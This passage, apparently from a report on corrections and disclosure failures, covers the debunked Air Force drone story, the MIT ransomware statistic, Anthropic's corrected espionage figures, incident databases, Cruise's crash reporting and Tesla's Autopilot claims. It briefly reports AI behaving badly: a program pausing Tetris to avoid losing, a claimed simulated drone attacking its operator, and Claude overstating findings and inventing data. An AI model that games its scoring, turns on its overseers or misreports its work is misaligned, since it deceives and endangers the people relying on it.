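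Hamilton stood by the lesson. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that systems that learn by earning points do surprise their designers, but usually because they take instructions literally or find loopholes in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. Hamilton was entitled to his view, but after 2 June it was one expert's prediction, with no experiment to support it.

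### Eight gangs and a figure of 80%

In April 2025 a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to extort money, typically by locking a victim's files. In the paper, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) counted 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminals. Two of the four authors were at MIT and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

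The subtitle does not follow from the count. The 2,272 attacks are the total for eight criminal groups, from LockBit with 815 to Funksec with 74. Siegel and colleagues classed each group as a user of AI and then counted all of its attacks, whether or not they involved AI. A group that used a chatbot once to edit a phishing email could therefore add hundreds of attacks to the "AI-driven" total.

Some of the evidence about the groups was also weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period the paper covers. Siegel and colleagues also described WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered", although both are malware from 2017 that spread without AI.

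Only the Air Force knew what tests it had run, but many outsiders could check a claim about ransomware. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, wrote that the paper described almost every major group as using AI "without any evidence" and that this was untrue. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that he and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, publicly ridiculed the paper. By then the statistic had been circulating for months. On 11 September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told readers of a security trade site that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

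MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also rewrote its article about the research and gave it a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. In an editor's note on the new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, MIT Sloan says it removed references to a working paper that is "being updated". MIT Sloan made the changes openly but did not explain them, so a manager who had used the 80% figure to justify a budget would not learn from either note that anyone had challenged it.

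Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This is hard to reconcile with a paper that promised "hard data and real-world evidence" and gave a percentage to two decimal places. If nobody yet had a way to measure AI use, the 80% figure should not have been in the title.

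Working papers exist partly to attract criticism, and the authors may have wanted time to check the objections before conceding them. That is a good reason to postpone a verdict, but it does not explain why MIT Sloan left out the objection, which would have fitted into one sentence. MIT has been much plainer about another paper, by a student. MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record* includes a letter in which the university said it had "no confidence" in the paper's data or findings, although privacy law prevented it from publishing the outcome of its review.

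According to Techzine, critics also pointed out that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. A company that sells security products can gain from alarming news about attackers, so its academic partners had even more reason to ask independent specialists to read the paper before April. These ties do not show that anybody inflated the figure.

### Anthropic's overnight correction

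Anthropic gave a clearer account of a mistake of its own. On 13 November 2025 it announced that it had found and stopped a spying operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to attack roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

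Anthropic's announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), originally gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". A dated note at the foot of the page gives both wordings and lists one other change, an extra link to the full report.

Anthropic's first figure was too high by a factor of hundreds. Only Anthropic could establish the true rate, because it held the records of what Claude had done. It did not say who noticed the error. An outsider might have, because Anthropic refers to "multiple operations per second" in the full report. If that wording was there from the first day, anyone who compared the two documents could have seen that they disagreed.

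Anthropic kept its claim, in the rest of the sentence, that human hackers could not possibly match such a speed. This is still true of a person at a keyboard, but ordinary scanning software without AI can also make several requests a second, so the corrected figure is much less remarkable than the original. In the full report Anthropic went further, writing that the tempo "proves" that the model was working autonomously. The speed does suggest that nobody was approving each request, but it is little evidence of how well Claude was choosing what to do. Anthropic itself reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

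Hamilton and Siegel had likewise kept their conclusions after losing the facts that made those conclusions striking. That can be legitimate, but the speaker owes readers a reason. Anthropic could have added a line on why several requests a second still supported its argument. Its note is still the best of these corrections because it shows exactly which words were wrong.

### Disputed events in the incident databases

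A false story can persist after news coverage ends if somebody enters it in a database. Editors curate the AI Incident Database, but an allegation is enough for an entry. The OECD's monitor groups news reports about the same event and depends on the quality of the outlets it follows.

That would have been little protection against the drone story, because well-known outlets carried it. *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (The Irish Times, 2023) attributed the account to Hamilton and a blog post and noted that no real person had been harmed, but the simulation it described had never happened. Under the OECD's definitions, a death inside a simulation would have been at most a hazard, since nobody was hurt, but a reader of the story would still have believed that the simulation took place.

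Researchers who use the databases inherit these problems. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. They first screened the monitor's records to remove those in which no harm had occurred or no AI system had contributed. But they coded the incidents from the database records and the articles cited there, so a mistake that every article repeated could survive.

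The AI Incident Database and the OECD do not require a company's agreement in their definitions of an incident. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could keep an event out of the record by denying it. But the entries therefore depend heavily on other people's accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues found that organisations that provide or deploy AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents. A fair database would therefore print a company's denial next to the allegation, with a link to any evidence the company offers.

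The AI Incident Database is well placed to correct false alarms. Anyone can make a submission, including the company concerned, and the database treats an event and any later lawsuit or investigation as one incident. Editors can therefore put a denial or a court ruling where readers of the original allegation will find it. But nobody has yet corrected the title of the Michael Williams entry. A leaderboard ranks contributors by their submissions, which encourages people to add entries more than to correct old ones.

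Labels for uncertainty would also help. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database marks the technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential", but Sidhu and colleagues found that no scheme in the database covers every entry. This label also concerns why a system failed, while the doubt about the drone was whether anything had happened at all. When a reported event turns out to be false, editors should mark the entry as disproved rather than delete it, so that people who have already cited it don't find a dead link with no explanation.

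### What publishers and researchers owe

Scharre told DefenseScoop that his first reaction to the drone story was to wonder "what actually happened?" The society's writers could have asked Hamilton that before they published, along with which simulation it was and who ran it. In their defence, and in VICE's, he looked like an ideal source, because he was in charge of testing AI for the Air Force and the story reflected badly on his employer. But his account, as the society printed it, named no system and gave no date, and a short email might have exposed the problem.

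A reporter for Defense News did ask on Thursday. Hamilton's unit replied that he was unavailable, and Friday's article opened with the Air Force's retreat from the story. An outlet determined to publish on Thursday night could have written that a colonel had described such a test at a conference and that the Air Force had not confirmed it, and put the same caution in the headline.

How long to wait before publishing depends on who could be hurt in the meantime. If patients are missing their insulin, a warning should go out within hours, even if half the facts are uncertain. No one needed an urgent warning about a simulated drone. Anthropic detected the spying campaign about two months before publishing and had already notified affected organisations, so it had time to compare its announcement with its own report. Siegel and colleagues were describing a trend over two years, so they also had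 time to check their claims.

Researchers have further duties because other people will quote their numbers without the surrounding text. Sivesind mentioned that the ransomware study was a working paper but presented its figure as settled. The best protection is to put the counting rule in the claim itself. "Eight groups that we believe use AI carried out 81% of recorded attacks" would have been a less striking subtitle, but critics could have gone straight to the weak point, the belief that those groups use AI.

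An author who learns of an error should correct it on the page where it appeared, quoting the wrong words and giving the right ones. An institution that is still checking can say which figure is in dispute. Outlets that repeated the claim have the same duty to their own readers, and the original author should write to those outlets because they may not know about the correction.

It is harder to say how many people a correction reaches. Sandboxx, a military news site, wrote a few weeks after the drone story that the correction had "gone largely ignored". Shanahan thought that a number of retractions had appeared very quickly, but that "the damage was done". These are impressions, and the tens of thousands of interactions that Channel 4 mentions cover only VICE's first version. VICE put its correction on the same page, so people who later followed an old link would have seen the new headline.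 But Lead Stories found an Instagram post that used a screenshot of the old headline, and people who saw only that would not have seen the new one.

Shanahan wanted the Air Force to let Hamilton sit down with 20 defence reporters and explain how the military tests its AI systems. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, the Air Force sent a one-sentence statement instead.

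## Cruise, 2023: a crash report that left out the worst fact

Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, also began by correcting a false story. On the night of 2 October 2023, news outlets reported that one of its driverless cars had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, but they did not mention that a human driver had hit her first, which Cruise could prove with video. By the next morning, Cruise's managers also knew that their car had then dragged the woman about 20 feet. For three weeks, the company did not volunteer that fact in words to reporters or regulators.

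The most detailed record is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own. The quoted messages are strong evidence of who knew what, but the firm's conclusions about motive deserve more caution because both companies were its clients.

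### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, reconstructed the crash in an appendix to Cruise's filing. At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing against the light paused in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A Nissan struck her at roughly 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her about three seconds after the Nissan did. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward again at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

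The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, whereas after a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to software engineer Luu's notes on the report, it could otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

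Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Cruise therefore had a good defence for the impact but none for the car driving on afterwards.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone in management learned of the dragging that night. Managers in an online "war room" were mostly discussing the news coverage. Shortly after midnight, press staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they believed was true.

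At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so". Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. During the meeting the chief operating officer told six senior colleagues, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved. Luu reproduces Vogt's reply, in which he suggested simulating what the robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's place because this "might be quite powerful". At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video that showed the whole incident.

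Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and considered amending the public statement. They decided against it because, as one participant recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that day, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published a version of it.

The statement was an honest mistake until that meeting. Afterwards Cruise had a duty to correct it, but repeated it instead. No reader would have taken "complete stop" to mean the fraction of a second for which the car did stop, though Cruise could have argued that this made the words literally true. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That would be a fair defence of saying nothing, but Cruise was giving reporters a misleading sentence and a clip that ended at the moment of impact.

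On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise whether the car had dragged the woman, as a city politician had told him. Cruise chose not to answer, to avoid starting another round of news. It kept the "complete stop" line in its prepared material until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

### What each audience received

Cruise dealt with three regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road safety agency. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides in them.

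| Audience | What Cruise said or showed | When Cruise first supplied evidence of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | From 2 October, a clip ending at the impact; on 3 October, the "complete stop" line | 24 October, in a blog post |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m.: a spoken summary and a video that cut out; 2:37 p.m.: a written report without the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m., by sending the full video |
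| DMV and highway patrol | 3 October, 11:30 a.m.: a spoken summary and a video whose ending they say they never saw | 13 October at the latest, by uploading the full video |
| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 p.m.: a telephone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October, by sending the full video with written answers |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m.: the full video, several times | During that meeting |

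### The video that was meant to speak for itself

Cruise planned for Wood to describe the crash at the meetings, play the full video and wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself", and the law firm concluded that the employees had tried in good faith to show it.

There is good evidence that Cruise had no plan to hide the video. Staff had prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved, and Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video less than three hours after their call. When the video played properly at the afternoon meeting, a city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. A company that wanted to conceal the dragging from the DMV would have been foolish to show it to other agencies on the same day, and the DMV did hear of it from another agency. On 12 October, according to a message that Luu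 quotes, a NHTSA official told a Cruise employee that the company had been "quite upfront".

By noon on 3 October, however, the plan had failed to inform regulators, and Cruise's lawyers knew it. Wood was presenting from home on a poor internet connection. After the NHTSA call, a company lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". After the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". She had called the movement the "biggest issue" before the first of these meetings. Anyone who relies on a video to disclose bad news, and then learns that the viewers missed it, has to tell them another way, and here a telephone call would have been enough.

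Cruise had also missed an obvious chance to disclose what the car had done during the NHTSA call. Someone on the call remarked that the last thing you would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or an official said it first, and the remark probably referred to the rescue. But the car had already done that, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

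Even with a perfect connection, the video was a poor substitute for telling viewers that the car had dragged someone. It had no sound and showed nine camera views at once. Cruise's vice-president of global government affairs watched it with an adviser to the mayor that morning and noticed that the car moved again, but not that it was dragging anyone. Some DMV officials may have looked away in shock after the first impact.

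What the DMV saw is still in dispute. Its officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the meeting said Wood had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The DMV's description would fit a full video that froze, but not the 12-second clip linked in the meeting's agenda, which ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel also thought the full video more likely, but rightly called the question "beside the point", since nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

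Cruise then made the DMV's suspicions worse. On 10 October the DMV asked for video from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer recording from six of them, which left out the low front views that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. Cruise uploaded the 45-second version only after officials objected.

### The federal duty to report

Cruise also had to describe the crash to NHTSA in writing. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) applied to a list of named companies and covered automated driving as well as driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. A company had to report a crash within one day of learning about it if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a pedestrian. It had to file an updated report on the tenth day. If it later received materially new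 or different information, it had to file another update by the 15th of the following month.

The order required a company without all the facts to report those it had and add the rest later. A company that found an error in its report had to contact NHTSA "as soon as possible" and identify the correction in its next report. The form called for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

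A paralegal at Cruise drafted the one-day report, and told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. Two company lawyers who did know reviewed his draft. They and their colleagues changed the statement that the Nissan had "launched" the woman into the robotaxi's path to say "deflected", but nobody discussed adding that the robotaxi then dragged her. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring only to her medical condition, and Cruise told NHTSA that there were "no updates".

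Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to. The updated report said the car had "attempted to pull over out of traffic, pulling the individual forward". Even then, one of the lawyers had argued that this fact could wait for a separate recall notice.

### How true sentences gave a false account

Luu reproduces the draft of the one-day report, which Cruise changed only slightly before filing. According to the draft, the woman walked into the road against a red light and stopped, and the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi "braked aggressively" but struck her soon afterwards. The Nissan's driver left, somebody called the police and an ambulance, and the ambulance took her away.

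Each of those sentences is true, or close to it. "Braked aggressively" is generous, since Exponent calculated that braking had slowed the car by only about half a mile per hour by the time it hit her. The larger problem is that, together, the sentences would lead any reader to think the car could not avoid a collision, stopped, and stayed where it was until help came.

The order covered the pull-over, although some employees argued that it asked only about the collision itself. The form refers to "post-crash details", and Cruise's own narrative continued past the collision to report what the Nissan's driver, the police and the ambulance did. By reporting these later events and omitting only what its own car did, Cruise implied that its car had done nothing more.

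Cruise violated NHTSA's order by leaving out a fact the agency had requested on its reporting form. NHTSA therefore did not have to prove that the omission made the rest of the report misleading, as an investor might have to.

The order required a written description of the crash, which the video did not replace. NHTSA also publishes crash reports, except for parts it accepts as confidential, so an incomplete narrative can mislead researchers and other companies who never see the video. Cruise's best defense is that the report deceived nobody because NHTSA already had the full video when the report arrived. The omission may have made little difference to NHTSA's officials, who told Cruise on 13 October that they had seen the dragging on the video.

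The rules have since loosened. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, companies have five days to report a serious crash and no longer have to file a separate ten-day report. They must still report materially new information within about a month and correct errors as soon as possible. The maximum penalty is now $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

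Five days is a reasonable time to establish what happened, though Cruise needed only one night. The loss of the ten-day report matters more, because that report gave companies a fixed date to review a hurried first account. Companies can also still ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that this lets them redact details that may be critical. In a case like Cruise's, the narrative might be the only place in the public record where the dragging appears.

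### Suspension and penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Twenty-one minutes later Cruise published a blog post that at last described the dragging. Cruise also said in the post that shortly after the crash it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video".

This was untrue of the CPUC, which did not receive the video until 19 October, two weeks after requesting it. The employee who telephoned the CPUC on 3 October says he offered to play the video and the analyst declined, but she has sworn that he made no such offer. Even by his account, Cruise did not share it then. He told a colleague so in an exchange that began about an hour before the post went up: "No, we didn't share, but we did offer."

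| Authority | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | State rules on unsafe driverless testing, and on acts or omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk to the public | Suspension of driverless permits |
| CPUC, 2024 | Incomplete information to the CPUC and misleading public comments | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | The Safety Act, for one-day and ten-day reports that broke the standing order | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
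| Justice Department, November 2024 | A criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise filed no written crash report with the DMV because it had concluded that it did not need to. The DMV required reports from companies operating under a testing permit, but Cruise's car was running under a deployment permit that night. The DMV relied instead on its general power over "any act or omission" that endangers the public, and treated Cruise's silence in the 3 October meeting as such an omission. Regulators with such a power can require candour even without a specific reporting rule.

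Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that Cruise habitually wrote crash descriptions with too little detail, which had done little harm until a serious crash.

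Intent was central to the criminal case. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. This wording comes from section 1519 of the federal criminal code, which covers falsified records. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise keeps to the terms of their agreement for three years. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating, publishing its internal investigation and parting with the employees responsible.

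Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Neither conclusion is neutral, because the law firm was working for Cruise and a company may admit more than it believes to avoid a trial. The messages suggest something in between. Nobody tried to destroy or withhold the full video, but two lawyers who knew the worst fact, and knew that NHTSA had not seen it on the call, let a written account go forward without it.

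### What the crash cost and what the account cost

Cruise's penalties, roughly $2.1 million in total, were all for what it said or left out, not for how the car drove. That total excludes anything Cruise paid the injured woman and the cost of taking its cars off the road. Fortune (2024) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, was also making inquiries by January 2024.

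It is harder to tell how much of the suspension was due to the car's behaviour and how much to Cruise's failure to disclose. The car's behaviour was one of the DMV's two grounds and might have been enough by itself, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, perhaps sooner. But the DMV acted eight days after a meeting at which one of its officials said that Cruise had "misled" them, and a highway patrol officer told Cruise that his side felt "punked". The DMV's list of what Cruise had to explain before it could return included why it had not shared complete data at the start.

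The recall would have happened anyway, because the fault was real. In early November Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. The delay had exposed other people to the same fault. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers had raised the possibility of grounding the fleet, but Vogt and the chief operating officer had refused, calling the data insufficient. Vogt considered the crash an extremely rare event. He may have been right, but the DMV could not judge that without knowing what had happened.

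Much of the senior leadership left, and in December 2023 Cruise cut 24% of its staff. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Those problems would have existed without the crash, but Cruise had lost months of driving, many of its senior managers and much of its regulators' trust while competitors kept operating.

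## Tesla: safety claims made to buyers, investors and crash investigators

Federal crash investigators removed Tesla from an investigation for telling the public too much, five years before Cruise lost its permits partly for telling officials too little about a crash. The dispute with Tesla concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead while a human driver watches the road. Buyers, investors, regulators and crash victims have since challenged what Tesla says about Autopilot and about the more advanced package it sells as Full Self-Driving. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected investors' complaint about Tesla's claims for this technology. Two weeks later, a California regulator ruled that the product names misled buyers.

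### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X on a freeway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The car left its lane near an exit and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 70 mph, killing Huang. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that cannot fine or regulate car makers, opened an investigation.

The NTSB depends on manufacturers for technical help, so it made Tesla a "party" to the investigation. A party's specialists work with the investigators and see some evidence before the public does. In return, the company agrees not to release information about the crash on its own. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, set out the rule in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018). Until the agency adopts its final report, only its staff may publish findings, and they publish only facts they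 have verified.

Tesla put two posts about the crash on its website in the first week. In the second, on 30 March, it wrote that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the impact. An NTSB spokesman said the agency was "unhappy". Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla releases "critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). On 6 April Sumwalt warned Musk by telephone that the NTSB usually removes parties that break the rule, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party.

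Huang's family then told a television station that he had complained about Autopilot steering towards the same barrier. Tesla responded on about 10 April that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, despite "multiple warnings" from the car. Sumwalt called Musk the next day to revoke Tesla's party status. Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the investigation. According to Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, it did so to pre-empt its removal.

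### Whether a company should wait for the investigators

The NTSB publicly explained the removal by saying that incomplete releases "often lead to speculation and incorrect assumptions" about the cause of a crash (KTVU, *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party*). Its later findings support this. In June 2018 the NTSB reported that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and that the car had sped up in the final seconds. Most readers of Tesla's April statement would have assumed that Huang ignored warnings about the barrier.

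In February 2020, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla was right about Huang's inattention, but it had presented that as the whole explanation. Huang had died and could not dispute it, and his family did not have the logs to check it.

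Tesla also had a serious argument against the agreement. It said the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot, a requirement "which we believe fundamentally affects public safety negatively", according to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*. The investigation took almost two years, and the rule did not bind the family, their lawyers or journalists. If Autopilot prevents crashes, as Tesla believes, an unanswered accusation could put drivers at risk by persuading them to turn it off. Tesla's first post was also clearly useful in disclosing that an earlier accident had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier and that nobody had replaced it. The NTSB later found that this had made Huang's injuries worse.

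Most of what Tesla released was less urgent. Knowing how many warnings Huang received would not have helped another driver approaching a similar exit. A warning that Autopilot could steer out of its lane there might have helped, and Tesla could have given one without discussing Huang. It could also have said that it disputed the family's account, had given its logs to the NTSB and had asked for permission to publish them. That would have answered the accusation without saying what caused the crash.

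Removal from the investigation did Tesla little harm. Reuters (2018) reported that the company might lose early access to some evidence but was now free to defend Autopilot vigorously. Sumwalt wrote that the NTSB still looked forward to working with Tesla on two other investigations. A company that cares more about the first week's headlines than about the final report may consider removal an acceptable penalty.

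### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The California DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits, also licenses car makers and dealers. State law forbids licence holders to publish a statement that they know, or with reasonable care should know, is untrue or misleading. The DMV does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive.

In July 2022 the California DMV filed complaints about Tesla's product names and some of the text on its website. In one passage, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2022), Tesla told customers that all they would need to do was "get in and tell your car where to go". In another, Tesla said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements and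 still could not in December 2025.

Tesla argued that it had told drivers many times that they must supervise the system, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla's lawyers also said "capability" described what the cars would do after future software updates. The future tense in "all you will need to do" gives this some support. But a customer who paid for Full Self-Driving Capability was buying a car that day, and "designed to be able to" describes the car on sale.

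The argument about supervision is better, because anyone who used the system for long would learn that it required their attention. The administrative law judge rejected it in November 2025. She found that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without the driver's constant attention, according to the Daily Dot. Electrek (2026) quotes her view that the name "Autopilot" belonged to an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge was right to give the names more weight than the instructions, because everybody who considers buying the car sees the name, while the warnings mainly reach people who read the manual or already own the car.

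The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

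Four days earlier Tesla had signed a complaint asking a Los Angeles court to overturn the decision. Tesla called the order "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). According to the trade site EVMagz, it argues that the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could operate without supervision. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Tesla kept its licences but still has reason to pursue the case, because people suing over crashes can cite an official finding that it misled buyers.

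The DMV's remedy changed future advertisements but gave nothing to people who had already bought the cars, and those buyers have had trouble suing as a group. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decertified a class action over Tesla's claims that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves. *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the court did so because there was no proof that every member had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. A regulator can act on what an advertisement would lead a reasonable person to believe, without finding out who read it.

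The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising nationally, brought a simpler case in November 2024 against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners. Evolv had advertised that its scanners detected weapons, ignored harmless belongings and were more accurate than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools. After one failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, the school raised the sensitivity and got false alarms about half the time. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. It said the FTC had objected to its past marketing, not to the technology's basic effectiveness. Evolv's claims were about measured performance, so the FTC could compare them with test results without deciding what a name implied. Advertisers need evidence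 for such claims before publishing them, and the same would apply to a developer that advertised how many attacks its model resists.

### How a true crash rate can mislead

Tesla has also used crash statistics to defend Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on, and one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it. It gave the American average as one crash for roughly every 670,000 miles. All three figures could be accurate without showing that Autopilot makes a Tesla more than five times safer, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

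People use Autopilot mainly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile because they have no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose that Autopilot makes no difference to safety, and that Teslas crash once every 5 million miles on freeways and once every million miles on other roads. Suppose also that owners drive 100 million miles with Autopilot on, mostly on freeways, and another 100 million with it off, mostly on other roads.

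| | Freeway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 18 + 10 = 28 | 3.6 million |
| System off | 20 million | 80 million | 4 + 80 = 84 | 1.2 million |

Driving with the system on looks three times safer, although the system has no effect on crashes. Even if the system caused a quarter more crashes on both kinds of road, there would be 35 crashes with it on, and driving with it on would still look 2.4 times safer.

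Different definitions of a crash can widen the gap. Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it says includes nearly every collision above about 12 mph. The American average includes crashes reported to the police, and in many of those no airbag deployed. If the police in the example recorded one crash without an airbag deployment for every crash with one, the 84 crashes would become 168, or one every 600,000 miles. Compared with that figure, the 3.6 million miles in the top row makes driving with the system look six times safer.

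Some of Tesla's choices are fair. It attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. But NHTSA's standing order uses a 30-second window. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

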